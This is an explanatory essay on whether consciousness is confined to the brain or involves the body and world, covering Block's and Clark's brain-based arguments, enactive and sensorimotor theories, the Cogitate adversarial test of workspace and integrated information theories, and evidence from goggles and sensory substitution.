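# Is consciousness in the brain, or in embodied action in a social world?

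## What does it mean to say that consciousness is confined to the brain?

Consciousness here means experience, such as seeing a colour, hearing a voice or having a toothache. Most scientists who study it look for its physical basis in the brain. Much of their work is based on a philosophical position called the brain-based view, which holds that brain activity alone is sufficient for experience and that the rest of the body and the outside world act only as causes of that activity.

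A minority of philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the view that consciousness is confined to the brain. In 1991, Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out the best-known alternative, enactive theory, which treats experience as an activity of a living body engaged with its surroundings. Some versions add that when people are together, their experience consists partly of the interaction between them.

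Defenders of the brain-based view and enactive theorists agree that human experience needs a brain, and that eyes, hands and surroundings have a great deal to do with what people experience. Their remaining disagreement is narrow, and stating it requires a few distinctions.

### Having an experience, and being conscious at all

The word "consciousness" covers several things. Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls it a "mongrel concept" and singles out phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. Block admits that he cannot define the notion without circularity, so he points to it with the synonym "experience" and with examples such as seeing, smelling and being in pain. He would add thoughts, desires and emotions. Small differences in experience also count, such as the difference between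 hearing a sound as coming from the left and hearing it as coming from the right.

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in one region of their visual field, yet when asked to guess whether a pattern there is horizontal or vertical, some of them guess reliably. In this condition, called blindsight, the brain picks up information about the pattern, but by their own account the patients have no visual experience of it. Finding the physical basis of experience therefore requires more than finding where the brain registers a stimulus.

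Being conscious at all is also different from being conscious of some particular thing. Philosophers call these creature consciousness and state consciousness, and Evan Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, show how laboratory experiments differ in which of the two they study. In one kind of experiment, researchers show a face to one of a volunteer's eyes and a house to the other. The pictures stay the same, but the volunteer sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, and the researchers look for brain activity that changes with the experience. The volunteer is awake throughout, so to study being conscious at all, researchers have to compare waking people with people under anaesthesia or in a coma, or compare waking with dreaming.

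Thompson and Cosmelli think that the main problem is why a creature is conscious at all, and they rest their case for the body on it. They think the face-and-house experiments don't address this problem, because every volunteer in them is already conscious. They also answer one of the philosopher Andy Clark's arguments for the brain-based view, but Clark writes mostly about particular experiences, such as seeing a scene or tasting a wine. An argument can succeed on one of these topics and have no bearing on the other.

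### What an experience is about, and the machinery behind it

A person can think that the beach is a long way off without the thinking itself happening a long way off. Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, uses this example to separate the content of a mental state, which is what it is about, from its vehicle, the physical machinery whose activity realises it. The same distinction applies to perception. When a person watches a car go by, the motion is in the street, but an important part of the machinery for seeing motion seems to be a small region of the visual cortex known as MT. People with damage there may see the world as a series of still moments.

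The distinction between the content of an experience and its mechanism is easiest to miss with pain. A person with toothache feels the pain in the tooth, but that location is part of the content of the experience, or how the pain seems to the sufferer. Whether the processes that realise the pain are in the tooth, the nerve or the brain is a question about mechanism, which attending to the pain cannot answer. Likewise, if some people's thoughts seem to occur just behind their eyes, that is no evidence for the brain-based view.

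Naive realists about perception hold that when a person sees a tomato, the tomato is itself part of the experience. Clark allows that their arguments, if they worked, might blur the line between content and vehicle, but he leaves them aside. The enactive theorists he does answer mostly argue that the machinery of consciousness extends beyond the brain.

### Causes and constituents

The two sides are arguing about the machinery of consciousness, and it is hard to tell a part of that machinery from something that merely acts on it. Clark uses a television as an example.

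A transmitter sends out a signal, and a television set turns the signal into a picture. If the transmitter is switched off, the picture disappears, and if the signal changes, the picture changes with it from moment to moment. Although the picture depends this closely on the transmitter, the transmitter is not part of what makes up the picture. The picture consists in the pattern of light on the screen, which the working parts of the set produce. If the set receives the same signal from a recording, the same picture appears with no transmitter involved.

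A television picture depends causally on the transmitter, which brings it about, and constitutively on the lit screen, which is part of what the picture consists in. A causal link does not become constitutive by becoming tighter or continuing through time. Clark accuses some enactive writing of wrongly inferring that the environment partly makes up experience from the claim that it drives experience.

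A process can take place entirely within the brain and still only cause consciousness, rather than be part of it. Block (2007), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, explains the word "constitutive" with the example of water, which hydrogen partly constitutes because water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen. Blood flow in the brain is causally necessary for consciousness, which soon stops without it. Activity in the upper brainstem, he thinks, is much more plausibly part of what being conscious is.

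Everyone knows where a television set ends, but nobody knows where the corresponding boundary lies for experience. A defender of the brain-based view treats the tomato, the light and the moving eyes as outside causes, like the transmitter, while an enactive theorist counts some of them as part of the set. The television example doesn't settle where to draw the line, so drawing it around the brain needs a separate argument. Clark concedes that drawing it there simply because it is the brain would be a prejudice. His own argument is based on the speed at which neural events have to be coordinated.

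### The smallest sufficient set

Block gave the dispute its sharpest formulation in a 2005 review of a book by the enactive philosopher Alva Noë. In a passage that Thompson and Cosmelli quote, he says the issue is what belongs to "the minimal metaphysically sufficient condition for perceptual experience". A condition is sufficient if the experience occurs whenever the condition holds, and minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. The word "metaphysically" widens the question from what happens in nature to what could happen at all, so it does not matter how the condition comes about.

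Take a person looking at a ripe tomato and list everything present: the tomato, the light, the eyes, the beating heart, the activity in the visual cortex and in the rest of the brain. Now strike out whatever could be missing while the experience stayed exactly the same. The remaining items are the smallest sufficient set. Block holds what he calls the orthodox view, on which nothing outside the brain survives the striking out. On his reading of Noë, the skilled, active body stays on the list. ("Brain" is a slightly loose word here. Clark writes of the brain and central nervous system together, so letting the spinal cord in would not embarrass him.)

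Even on the orthodox view, the brain activity that suffices for an experience includes more than a brain scan may suggest. The fusiform face area, a patch at the bottom of the temporal lobe, becomes more active when a person sees a face. Block remarks that he has never heard anyone claim that such a patch, kept alive in a bottle, would have an experience of a face, or any experience. He therefore distinguishes the core neural basis of an experience from its total neural basis. The core basis makes it an experience of a face rather than of a house. The total basis suffices for the experience, and includes whatever brain activity makes the person conscious at all.

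Neuroscientists ask nearly the same question when they look for a neural correlate of consciousness, meaning the smallest set of neural events jointly sufficient for a given experience. By definition, this set contains only neural events. Thompson and Cosmelli point out that even the total neural basis is sufficient only given certain background conditions, which normally include other parts of the body and the environment. Block regards these conditions as only causes of experience, in the way that air and light are causes of bananas. Thompson and Cosmelli think some of them belong in the set.

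The enactive theorists also object that Block has asked the wrong question. They offer their theory as an explanation of perception, and they think the mere possibility of experience without a body gives neuroscientists almost no guidance about what an explanation must include. The philosopher Susan Hurley, on whose work they draw, had distinguished the question of what fixes an experience from the question of what explains it. Even if there were never a difference in experience without a difference in the brain, an explanation of the experience might still have to mention the body. In much of the dispute, Block argues that the brain fixes experience, and the enactive theorists reply that the brain does not explain it.

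### Four claims

"Consciousness is not just in the brain" can mean at least four things. In rising order of strength:

1. The influence claim: the body and the world shape what people experience.
2. The living-body claim: the living body beyond the brain is part of the machinery of experience.
3. The action claim: a person's skilled action in the world is part of the machinery.
4. The interaction claim: interaction with other people is part of the machinery.

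Everybody accepts that what the body does can influence experience. In Clark's example, turning your head brings a pink elephant into view. The movement changes your experience, perhaps simply by changing what your brain is doing.

Thompson and Cosmelli defend the living-body claim about being conscious at all. They argue that the brain and the processes that keep an organism alive regulate each other so closely that nobody can explain consciousness from neurons alone.

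In *Action in Perception*, Noë describes perception as "a kind of skillful activity of the body as a whole", and models it on touch rather than vision. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, gives the example of a blind person tapping around a cluttered space, who perceives it bit by bit through movement. If perceiving is an activity of this kind, the things a person acts on may be part of it. Noë suggests that the physical basis of a wine's taste could include the wine itself, the tongue and the rolling of one over the other. The general thesis, which Clark calls the extended conscious mind, is that the physical machinery of some experiences includes parts of the body or world outside the nervous system. Clark also notices that Noë's version is ambiguous about whether experience depends on present movement or on the know-how behind the movement, which a person keeps while sitting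 still.

The usual starting point for the interaction claim is *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?* (De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher, 2010), which distinguishes three roles that interaction might play in people's understanding of one another. It might be part of the context, enable the understanding, or be a constituent of it. The interaction claim needs the constitutive role, because something can enable a thing without being part of it, as a transmitter enables a television picture. The paper is also about understanding another person, which is not the same as having an experience. The experiment in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* comes nearer to experience. Its hypothesis was that one participant would clearly experience the other's presence only when the two managed to coordinate their movements, much as one person can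 give something only if another receives it.

Evidence for a weaker claim in the list does not establish a stronger one. What a person sees changes when they move their head, which supports the influence claim, but defenders of the brain-based view expect this too. If Thompson and Cosmelli are right that consciousness requires a self-regulating body, it does not follow that it requires action, because a person lying motionless in bed has such a body. The blind person with the cane may be alone in the room, so that example does not show that consciousness depends on other people. Evidence against a stronger claim does not necessarily count against a weaker one either. If a completely paralysed person went on having ordinary experiences, that would be a problem for the action claim, at least if it concerns present movement, but not for the living-body claim.

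The claims also vary in how much experience they cover. The extended conscious mind thesis covers only some experiences. Clark rejects it, but points out that dreams cannot refute it, because seeing might depend on the outside world even though dreaming does not.

"Joint awareness" can mean two people's mutual awareness of each other or of something they both attend to, which is the subject of experiments such as *Joint Perception of a Shared Object*. It can also mean a single experience that two subjects share. Two people can be aware of each other to any degree without having such an experience.

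## What is the case for locating consciousness in the brain?

Much of the case comes from experiments in which a person's experience changes while the thing in front of them stays the same. Any brain activity that changes along with the experience is a candidate for its neural correlate. Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, described the search for such correlates as arguably the cornerstone of the then-recent revival of consciousness science.

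### Changing the experience without changing the picture

If researchers show people a face and then a house, brain activity will differ, but this proves little about experience because the light entering the eyes differs too. Binocular rivalry, the effect used in the face-and-house experiments, avoids this problem because the light stays constant and only the experience switches.

Frank Tong and colleagues ran one of these experiments in a brain scanner in 1998. They first located two areas of cortex in each volunteer, the fusiform face area and its counterpart for houses and scenes, the parahippocampal place area. The volunteers then looked through coloured filters that showed a face to one eye and a house to the other, and pressed a button whenever the picture they saw changed. When what they saw switched from the house to the face, activity rose in the face area and fell in the place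 area, and the opposite happened when it switched back. The researchers then alternated the two pictures on the screen, and the swings in brain activity were no larger than they had been during rivalry. Activity in these two areas therefore followed what the person saw during rivalry, even though what reached the eyes did not change.

Masking works on the same principle. The experimenter flashes a picture for a few hundredths of a second and immediately follows it with a pattern. With the right timing, people see the picture on some trials and miss it on others, and the experimenter compares the recordings from the two kinds of trials.

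Both methods pick up more than experience, because people who notice a switch also attend to it, decide what they saw and press a button. Some researchers therefore infer the switches from eye movements instead of button presses, and some of the signals that had seemed to go with experience then disappear.

Taschereau-Dumouchel, Hwang and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science*. They argue that most current "markers" of consciousness track a general capacity to process information. When rivalry or masking makes a picture invisible, it often also stops the brain from processing the picture in other ways, such as working out what kind of thing it shows. A signal that comes and goes with the experience may therefore come from that processing rather than from the experience. Two of them, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux, favour theories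 that separate experience sharply from processing, so they have a stake in the argument, but the confound is real whichever theory is right. It also affects Tong's result, since the face area may be active because the brain is identifying a face, whether or not that activity is part of seeing one.

Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues recommend studying conditions in which what people experience doesn't match what their brains process. One is blindsight, and another is hemispatial neglect, in which people are unaware of things on one side of space. Both result from brain injury, the other main source of evidence for the brain-based view.

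### What brain damage takes away

Block (2004) considers a certain kind of activity in area MT (also called V5) the likely neural basis of visual experience as of motion. Philosophers write "as of" because the experience can occur when nothing is moving. For example, after someone stares at a waterfall, a rock beside it seems to drift upwards.

In 1983, Josef Zihl and colleagues described the best-known patient with damage in this region, a woman researchers call L.M. She could still recognise objects, see colours, and tell by sound or touch that something was moving. But she had trouble pouring tea, because the liquid looked frozen, and crossing the road, because a car that had seemed far away was suddenly near. Her eyes, limbs and surroundings were normal, but a brain injury had taken away her visual experience of motion and left most of her other visual experience.

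In a passage that Clark quotes, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that every part of the body people can feel is represented in the brain, and that damage to the relevant brain area removes the feeling. Nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity varies with experience in both content and timing. This is probably the best short argument for the brain-based view, because it compares the brain with the rest of the body. If the rest of the body helped produce experience, one might expect at least some of its cells to behave as the neurons in the face area do.

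Lesions show that a region is necessary, at least for a person whose brain is otherwise organised in the usual way, but not that it is sufficient. L.M.'s case shows that seeing motion requires a working MT, but it doesn't show what else is required.

### Four theories of the mechanism

A list of correlates would not explain why some brain activity goes with experience and some does not. Four theories dominate attempts to explain this.

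The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed global neuronal workspace theory from an earlier psychological idea. The brain does many specialised jobs at once without consciousness. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when a widespread network suddenly amplifies it, which supporters call "ignition", and broadcasts it, making it available for speech, memory and decision-making. Supporters place the network in higher sensory and parietal regions and above all in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

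The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself. A quantity called phi measures how much of that power would be lost if the network were divided into parts. Tononi and colleagues expect the network with the highest phi to lie mainly towards the back of the cortex, in what they call the posterior "hot zone". Neurons that are silent at a given moment still count, because they could have influenced the others. As the review *Consciousness in the Brain* (2026) explains, the theory applies in principle to any physical system with the right causal structure, so placing human consciousness in the cortex is a further, empirical claim.

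According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals from the eyes forward through the visual areas produces no experience by itself. Experience begins when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones and the exchange continues. The visual cortex can do this alone, so a person could have a visual experience that never reaches the frontal regions and that they could not report.

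According to higher-order theories, a pattern of brain activity that represents a red apple becomes a conscious experience only when the brain also represents that pattern. A researcher interviewed by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funds tests of these theories, said this second representation is "probably" in frontal cortex, "though nobody is certain". Some supporters think the frontal cortex supplies the content of the experience, while others think it only makes a person conscious of content held in visual areas.

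All four theories place the mechanisms of human consciousness in the brain, but they differ on which part and which kind of activity are responsible.

### Front or back: the Cogitate experiment

For years, supporters of each theory mostly gathered evidence for it. In an adversarial collaboration, rivals agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest such collaboration so far. The group, called the Cogitate Consortium, included Dehaene and Tononi, but researchers with no commitment to either theory collected and analysed the data.

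The experiment had 256 participants. Researchers recorded brain activity in 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, and in 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. Everyone watched a sequence of clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and had to spot two particular targets, such as one face and one object. When the targets were a face and an object, the letters were irrelevant to the task, but participants still saw them. The researchers could therefore look for activity that occurred whether or not an image mattered to the task.

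Each side committed itself to three predictions:

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about what the person sees? | Mainly the back of the cortex, and adding prefrontal activity gives no improvement | The prefrontal cortex must carry it too |
| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture does | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it goes, with little activity in between |
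| Which areas synchronise? | Early visual areas with face or object areas, for as long as the experience lasts | Face or object areas with the prefrontal cortex, briefly |

To test where the brain held information about the picture, the team trained a program to guess from brain activity what the person was looking at. With the electrode recordings, the program told faces from objects more than 95% of the time using the back of the cortex and about 70% of the time using the prefrontal cortex, where chance would be 50%. These results fit both theories. But the program could tell which way a face was turned only when it used recordings from the back of the cortex, not the prefrontal ones. The participants plainly saw which way the faces pointed, so if the workspace broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, that information should have been in the prefrontal cortex too. As Tononi's side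 had predicted, adding prefrontal activity to activity from the back did not improve the guesses.

The results on duration were worse for the workspace theory, because none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded both when the picture appeared and when it disappeared. Ferrante and colleagues do not think their methods missed the response, since the same analysis found the pattern in ten electrodes in visual areas, and the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the pictures first appeared. At the back of the cortex, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture lasted, which was enough to meet integrated information theory's prediction. The support is weak, though, because only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded most to faces behaved this way, and information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although the face stayed in view.

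Integrated information theory failed its most direct test, which was on synchrony. It predicted lasting synchrony in the fast gamma band between the early visual areas and the face and object areas, but the synchrony found was early, brief and at low frequencies. The test was weaker here than elsewhere because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The agreed measure did not support the workspace theory either, though a different measure, which the team tried afterwards, did show the predicted link between the prefrontal cortex and the face and object areas.

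The consortium declined to name a winner. The integrated information side took the results as support for its claim that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness, and the workspace side published its own interpretation. The dispute was heated. Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* reports that many experts had signed an open letter in 2023 arguing that integrated information theory was false and unscientific.

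In *No Support Beyond Reach*, Chis-Ciure (2026) objects to this way of claiming success. Both theories have an abstract core (integrated information, or the workspace) and a proposal about where in the brain that core is realised, and the experiment tested only the proposals about the brain. If those proposals had failed, each side could have moved its theory to another region and kept the core. Chis-Ciure's rule is that a successful prediction supports a claim only if its failure would have counted against that same claim, and only if the researchers settled this before seeing the data. On that rule, the result supports integrated information theory's proposal about posterior activity but not its mathematics.

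### Testing a theory that makes action necessary

Since Cogitate, researchers have set up several more of these contests. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. The ETHOS project, led by Stephen Fleming of University College London, compares versions of higher-order theory.

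INTREPID, a third project, matters most here because one of its three theories gives action an essential role. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025) compares integrated information theory, neurorepresentationalism and the neuroscientist Karl Friston's active inference. According to neurorepresentationalism, the brain builds experience by forming hypotheses about the causes of its sensory input. According to active inference, creatures reduce their uncertainty about the world by choosing where to look and what to attend to, and what they are conscious of cannot change without such choices. Neurorepresentationalists consider movement important for perception but not essential to it.

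*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment meant to decide the point. It uses motion-induced blindness, an illusion in which a still object at the edge of vision disappears from experience while a pattern rotates across the screen. A volunteer stares at a central dot, with a face off to one side, and presses a button when the face vanishes. After a short delay, the dot changes colour. In the active condition, the volunteer then looks towards where the face was and presses a button as soon as it reappears. In the passive condition, the volunteer's eyes stay on the dot while the whole display shifts until the face is in the centre of view, replaying an eye movement recorded on an earlier active trial. The image therefore moves across the retina in the same way in both conditions, but the volunteer causes the movement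 only in the active one.

Friston's side predicts that the face will come back sooner when the volunteer looks. If it doesn't, Robinson and colleagues would count that as strong evidence against active inference. In a second experiment, the computer removes the face just before the volunteer's gaze reaches it. This tests whether looking lets people see a face they would miss when it drifts into view. The team planned to test 55 people, with parallel runs in Melbourne and Jena, and was collecting data when it published the protocol in December 2025.

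Even a clear success for active inference would give the enactive theorists little support. "Action" in this theory includes shifting one's attention without moving, which could happen entirely inside the brain. Robinson and colleagues also concede that removing all active inference would probably make the volunteer unconscious, so they test the weaker prediction that reducing it slows changes in experience. When people move their eyes, the brain issues a command and can anticipate the result, so a defender of the brain-based view could attribute any difference between the two conditions to those internal signals. The other two theories are also compatible with a small advantage for looking, so the experiment could weaken the case for active inference more than it could strengthen it.

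### From correlation to location

These experiments held the participants' bodily conditions constant. Tong's volunteers, for example, were breathing, their hearts were beating, and their open eyes were receiving light from two pictures throughout. Holding these conditions constant is a good way to find which brain activity goes with seeing a face, but it means the experiments cannot show how much the experience depends on them. Block treats such background conditions as mere causes of experience, while Thompson and Cosmelli want to count some of them as part of its machinery.

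Chis-Ciure's rule also applies to the brain-based view. If every prediction in the Cogitate experiment had failed, neuroscientists would have looked for consciousness elsewhere in the brain, or in another kind of neural activity. No result would have counted against the claim that the brain is sufficient for consciousness, so none of the results supports it. Noë and Thompson made much the same point in a 2004 reply to their critics, writing that most neuroscientists assume that for every experience there is a neural process sufficient for it. The search for correlates starts from this assumption.

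Clark himself offers an analogy for how the assumption might fail. A large orchestra may be unable to play in a particular way without its conductor. Similarly, some experiences might need a sequence of neural events that can occur in nature only when a body and its surroundings drive it. A researcher recording from the brain would find that sequence every time the experience occurred, but could not tell from the recordings whether the sequence alone could produce the experience.

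Clark prefers a thought experiment that asks whether an exact copy of someone's brain activity, created by a freak accident without any of the usual causes, would have that person's experience. Noë thinks a copy of a single moment would have no experience, because experience is an activity that takes time. Clark replies that the accident need only last long enough to copy the whole sequence as it unfolds, and he expects that this copy would have the experience. But this is a judgement about an imaginary case, and Susan Hurley had pointed out that a philosopher guided by natural science may refuse to treat such cases as evidence about the mechanisms that actually produce experience. Dreams and direct brain stimulation are the closest real cases to Clark's accident, and they are much more direct evidence than binocular rivalry about whether brain activity is sufficient for experience.

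### Do the contents match?

Another argument from correlation to sufficiency concerns what neural systems represent. If researchers found a neural system that represented exactly what a person was experiencing, it would be natural to conclude that this system was the basis of the experience and that nothing else was needed. This reasoning relies on what Noë and Thompson (2004) call the matching-content doctrine, which holds that the first task of the neuroscience of consciousness is to find neural systems whose contents systematically match the contents of experience. They accept that consciousness depends causally on the brain, but they doubt that such a match exists.

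Neuroscientists usually work out what a visual neuron represents from its receptive field, the patch of the visual scene to which it responds. If a cell fires most when a vertical line appears in one small region, they take its content to be something like "vertical line here". A person looking at the line sees it standing out from a background and from a particular position, and could look away or study it more closely. Noë and Thompson hold that all of this is part of the content of the person's experience but not of the cell's content. The two contents may agree, because both concern a vertical line at the same place, but they do not match.

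Supporters of the neural correlate programme were not persuaded. One published reply, *Have Noe and Thompson cast doubt on the neural correlates of consciousness*, reconstructs each of the arguments in the same form. The first premise is that the doctrine has a certain consequence, the second is that this consequence is false, and the conclusion is that the doctrine is false. The reply contends that Noë and Thompson never name a consequence that makes both premises true. Their argument is also strongest against single cells. A large population of neurons, or the whole brain over several seconds, might represent the background, the point of view and the possibilities for looking further, and nothing about receptive fields rules this out.

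Even if no neural system has the same content as any experience, the machinery of experience could still lie entirely within the head. The brain could be sufficient for an experience without containing a representation that shares its content, just as the workings of a television are sufficient for a picture of a horse although no single component depicts one. To show that the machinery extends further, Noë and Thompson need a positive reason to think that seeing is something a person does with their body, so that the point of view and the possibilities for movement are part of the experience's physical basis as well as part of what it is like.

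## How could seeing consist in what the body does?

Noë and Thompson's doubts about matching content left them needing a positive account of seeing as something people do with their bodies. The fullest such account is the sensorimotor theory. Noë had put it forward three years earlier with Kevin O'Regan, an experimental psychologist who had worked on eye movements in reading, in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë 2001). On this theory, seeing is a way of exploring the world, and people can see because they have a practical grasp of how their sensory input changes as they move.

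The theory starts from the question of why activity in some nerve cells goes with seeing a colour and activity in others with hearing a voice, when cells carrying signals from the eye and the ear do much the same thing. A common answer, which goes back to the physiologist Johannes Müller, is that the activity is visual because it comes from the retina and goes to the visual cortex. O'Regan and Noë think that where activity occurs in the brain does not explain why it should feel like sight. They make the same objection to every other proposed neural correlate, because one can always ask why that kind of activity goes with that kind of experience.

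### Laws of movement and input

They look instead at how each kind of input responds to movement. Let m be a movement, e the surroundings (including where the perceiver stands in them) and Δs the resulting change in what reaches the sense organs. Then

Δs = f(m, e)

where f is a sensorimotor contingency, a lawful way in which sensory input changes as the perceiver moves. The formula is shorthand for laws that O'Regan and Noë state in words. Each sense has its own f, because eyes and ears differ in build and pick up different things.

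Take a ball 0.2 metres wide. The angle it fills in the visual field is 2 × arctan(width ÷ (2 × distance)), which comes to 5.7 degrees at 2 metres and 11.4 degrees at 1 metre. If the ball also buzzes, walking that metre towards it makes the buzz about 6 decibels louder in the open air, but the buzz does not expand as the image does. Other movements separate the two senses further:

| What the perceiver does | Effect on the light reaching the eyes | Effect on the sound reaching the ears |
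|---|---|---|
| Walks from 2 metres to 1 metre | The ball's image doubles in width | The buzz gets louder |
| Moves only the eyes, 10 degrees to the right | The image slides across the retina | None |
| Blinks | The image disappears | None |
| Turns the head 30 degrees but keeps looking at the ball | The image stays at the centre of view | The buzz reaches one ear about a quarter of a millisecond before the other |

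According to O'Regan and Noë, differences of this sort make seeing unlike hearing. Riding a horse feels different from riding a motorcycle, and nobody thinks we need an inner essence of horse-riding to explain why.

They compare the brain to engineers steering a remote-controlled submarine around the wreck of the *Titanic* after a sea monster has mixed up the connections in the control cable. The lights and dials no longer mean anything, but by trying the controls and watching what changes, the engineers could work out which lights belong to the cameras and which levers move the vessel.

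Some of the laws, such as the effect of a blink, come from the sense organ. Others come from the objects. A coin's outline narrows to an ellipse as the coin turns, and a jug's handle disappears behind the jug. Hands can close around a whole object, so touch follows different laws. The neatest example is a straight line, which O'Regan and Noë assume for simplicity to be infinitely long. If the eye moves along the line, its image stays on the same receptors and the input does not change. This would be true even if the optic nerve were tangled or the retina corrugated, so a brain could detect straightness without containing anything straight.

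### Knowing the laws

When a missile that tracks an aircraft by camera turns left, the image of the aircraft shifts to the right. A working guidance system adjusts to these shifts. If the system breaks, the camera still registers the image, but the missile can no longer use it properly. O'Regan and Noë say that the working system has "mastery" of the contingencies between its movements and the image, and that an animal needs the same mastery to see.

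Mastery is know-how. Nobody could list the distortions that a curved surface goes through as the eyes move over it, yet people with new glasses notice straight away that things distort in unfamiliar ways when they move their heads. A blind person who holds a bottle without moving their hand gets very little sensation from it, but feels a whole bottle. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay explained this by saying that the brain is ready for the bottle to narrow if the hand slides up to the neck, and to feel rough if it slides down to the label. O'Regan and Noë, who take the example from MacKay, think seeing a bottle works in the same way. A person can see without constantly moving, but has to be using the relevant know-how, since everyone also knows the laws for thousands of things they are not looking at.

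People with optic ataxia, which results from damage to the parietal cortex, can describe an object's position and tilt fairly well but cannot reach for it accurately, so they seem to see without the skill to act on what they see. Noë replies that seeing requires knowing how sensory input changes with movement, which is different from knowing how to grasp things, and that these patients may well have kept that knowledge. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because it is less clear what behaviour would show that someone sees without the required knowledge.

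For O'Regan and Noë, being conscious of something requires more than mastery of how sensory input changes with movement. A driver deep in conversation steers around the car ahead without noticing that it is red. They compare the driver to an autopilot as far as the colour is concerned. The driver becomes aware of the red by using that mastery in thinking, planning or talking.

The account depends heavily on this step, because the missile presumably has no experience, and it differs from the attentive driver in that the driver's information is available for thought and speech. Global workspace theorists say something very similar about broadcasting, which they place in the brain. The contingencies may therefore explain why an experience is visual without explaining why there is any experience. Hurley and Noë in effect accept this division in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, where they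 set aside why brain activity goes with experience at all and ask only why it goes with one kind of experience rather than another.

Other enactive theorists think the sensorimotor account is incomplete. Thompson, in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, objects that it pays too little attention to the agent who moves and to how people feel their own bodies without attending to them. For example, someone who picks up a hot cup of tea perceives the cup and also feels the heat in their fingers.

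### Changing the laws

If seeing requires this know-how, it should be possible to have normal visual stimulation and still be unable to see. Noë calls this "experiential blindness" and gives two examples.

One example is people born with cataracts who later have them removed. A patient known as S.B. saw only a blur where the surgeon's face was, and realised it was a face because a voice was coming from it. A month later he still did not look around a room when he sat down. Noë takes this to show that surgery had given S.B. sensations but not sight. He concedes, however, that the sensations themselves may be abnormal after the visual cortex has gone years without proper input.

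Later work weakens the example further. In 2011, Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues reported testing five young people in India, aged 8 to 17, within two days of surgery. After seeing a block-like shape, they picked it out of a pair by sight 92% of the time, but after only feeling it they did so 58% of the time, little better than chance. They could therefore tell shapes apart by sight almost at once, which is hard to reconcile with Noë's view that such sensations have no content. They still had to learn to match the look of a shape to its feel, and some improved within a week.

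Noë's other example is goggles that bend or reverse the incoming light. The psychologist Ivo Kohler fitted a volunteer with prism spectacles, and the volunteer saw walls slant, trucks bend and roads arch whenever he moved his head. The light reaching his eyes was sharp and full of information, but his old expectations about movement no longer held. Noë reports that such wearers adapt in stages. At first, things on the left look as if they are on the right, though they still feel and sound as if they are on the left. Then touch and hearing come to agree with vision. If wearers explore actively, they finally see things the right way round. The psychologist James Taylor described a man who practised cycling in reversing goggles until the buildings looked the right way round, though the writing on them stayed back to front until he practised reading.

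The psychologist Charles Harris thought Taylor had misdescribed what happened. In his view, vision stays reversed, the felt position of the limbs changes to match it, and the reversed scene comes to seem normal, as mirror writing does with practice. Hurley and Noë reply that if a wearer has recovered all the know-how, there is no further sense in which the experience is still reversed. They present this as a prediction of their theory and admit it could be difficult to verify.

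A 1999 study by David Linden and colleagues partly tested it. Four people wore inverting goggles for six to ten days. They quickly learned to act normally, but none said that the world looked upright again. The researchers also used shaded pictures, which look like bumps or hollows depending on whether the light seems to come from above or below. How the wearers saw them confirmed that their vision was still inverted. This is better evidence than Taylor's reports from one man, and it suggests that people can regain much of the know-how without the change in experience that the theory predicts. A defender of the theory could say that ten days is too short to regain all the know-how.

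### Seeing through the skin

In the late 1960s, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues built a device that turned camera images into patterns of touch. Blind volunteers sat in a dentist's chair with a 20-by-20 grid of vibrating points in its back, and steered the television camera that controlled the points. Later versions used head-mounted cameras and stimulated the thigh or the tongue. At first, users feel a pattern on the skin. After training, which Hurley and Noë say can take as little as a few minutes, they report objects out in front of them, some partly hidden behind others. Clark notes that some trained users duck when a ball comes towards their heads.

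According to Bach-y-Rita, the change happens only if users control the camera. If it stays still or someone else moves it, they go on feeling patterns on the skin. Hurley and Noë think their theory predicts this. The skin and the part of the brain that serves it are the same before and after training, but a user who controls the camera discovers that the patterns now change as things do in sight. They grow as the user approaches an object, shift the opposite way when the user turns, and vanish when something opaque blocks the view.

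The camera result supports a role for action, but the passive group may fail because they lack information about the camera's movement. People who move a camera know when and how far it moved, while people who only receive its signals cannot tell a moving camera from a moving object. A fairer test would give the passive group that information in some other way while someone else moves the camera.

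People disagree about what trained users experience. Noë calls the experience vision-like and thinks the likeness comes in degrees. On his view, it is only partly visual because a few hundred vibrating points respond to movement far more crudely than a retina does, and a better device would make it more visual. He gives the same answer to Clark and Josefa Toribio, who had accused the theory of "sensorimotor chauvinism", meaning that it implies only creatures with bodies exactly like ours could see.

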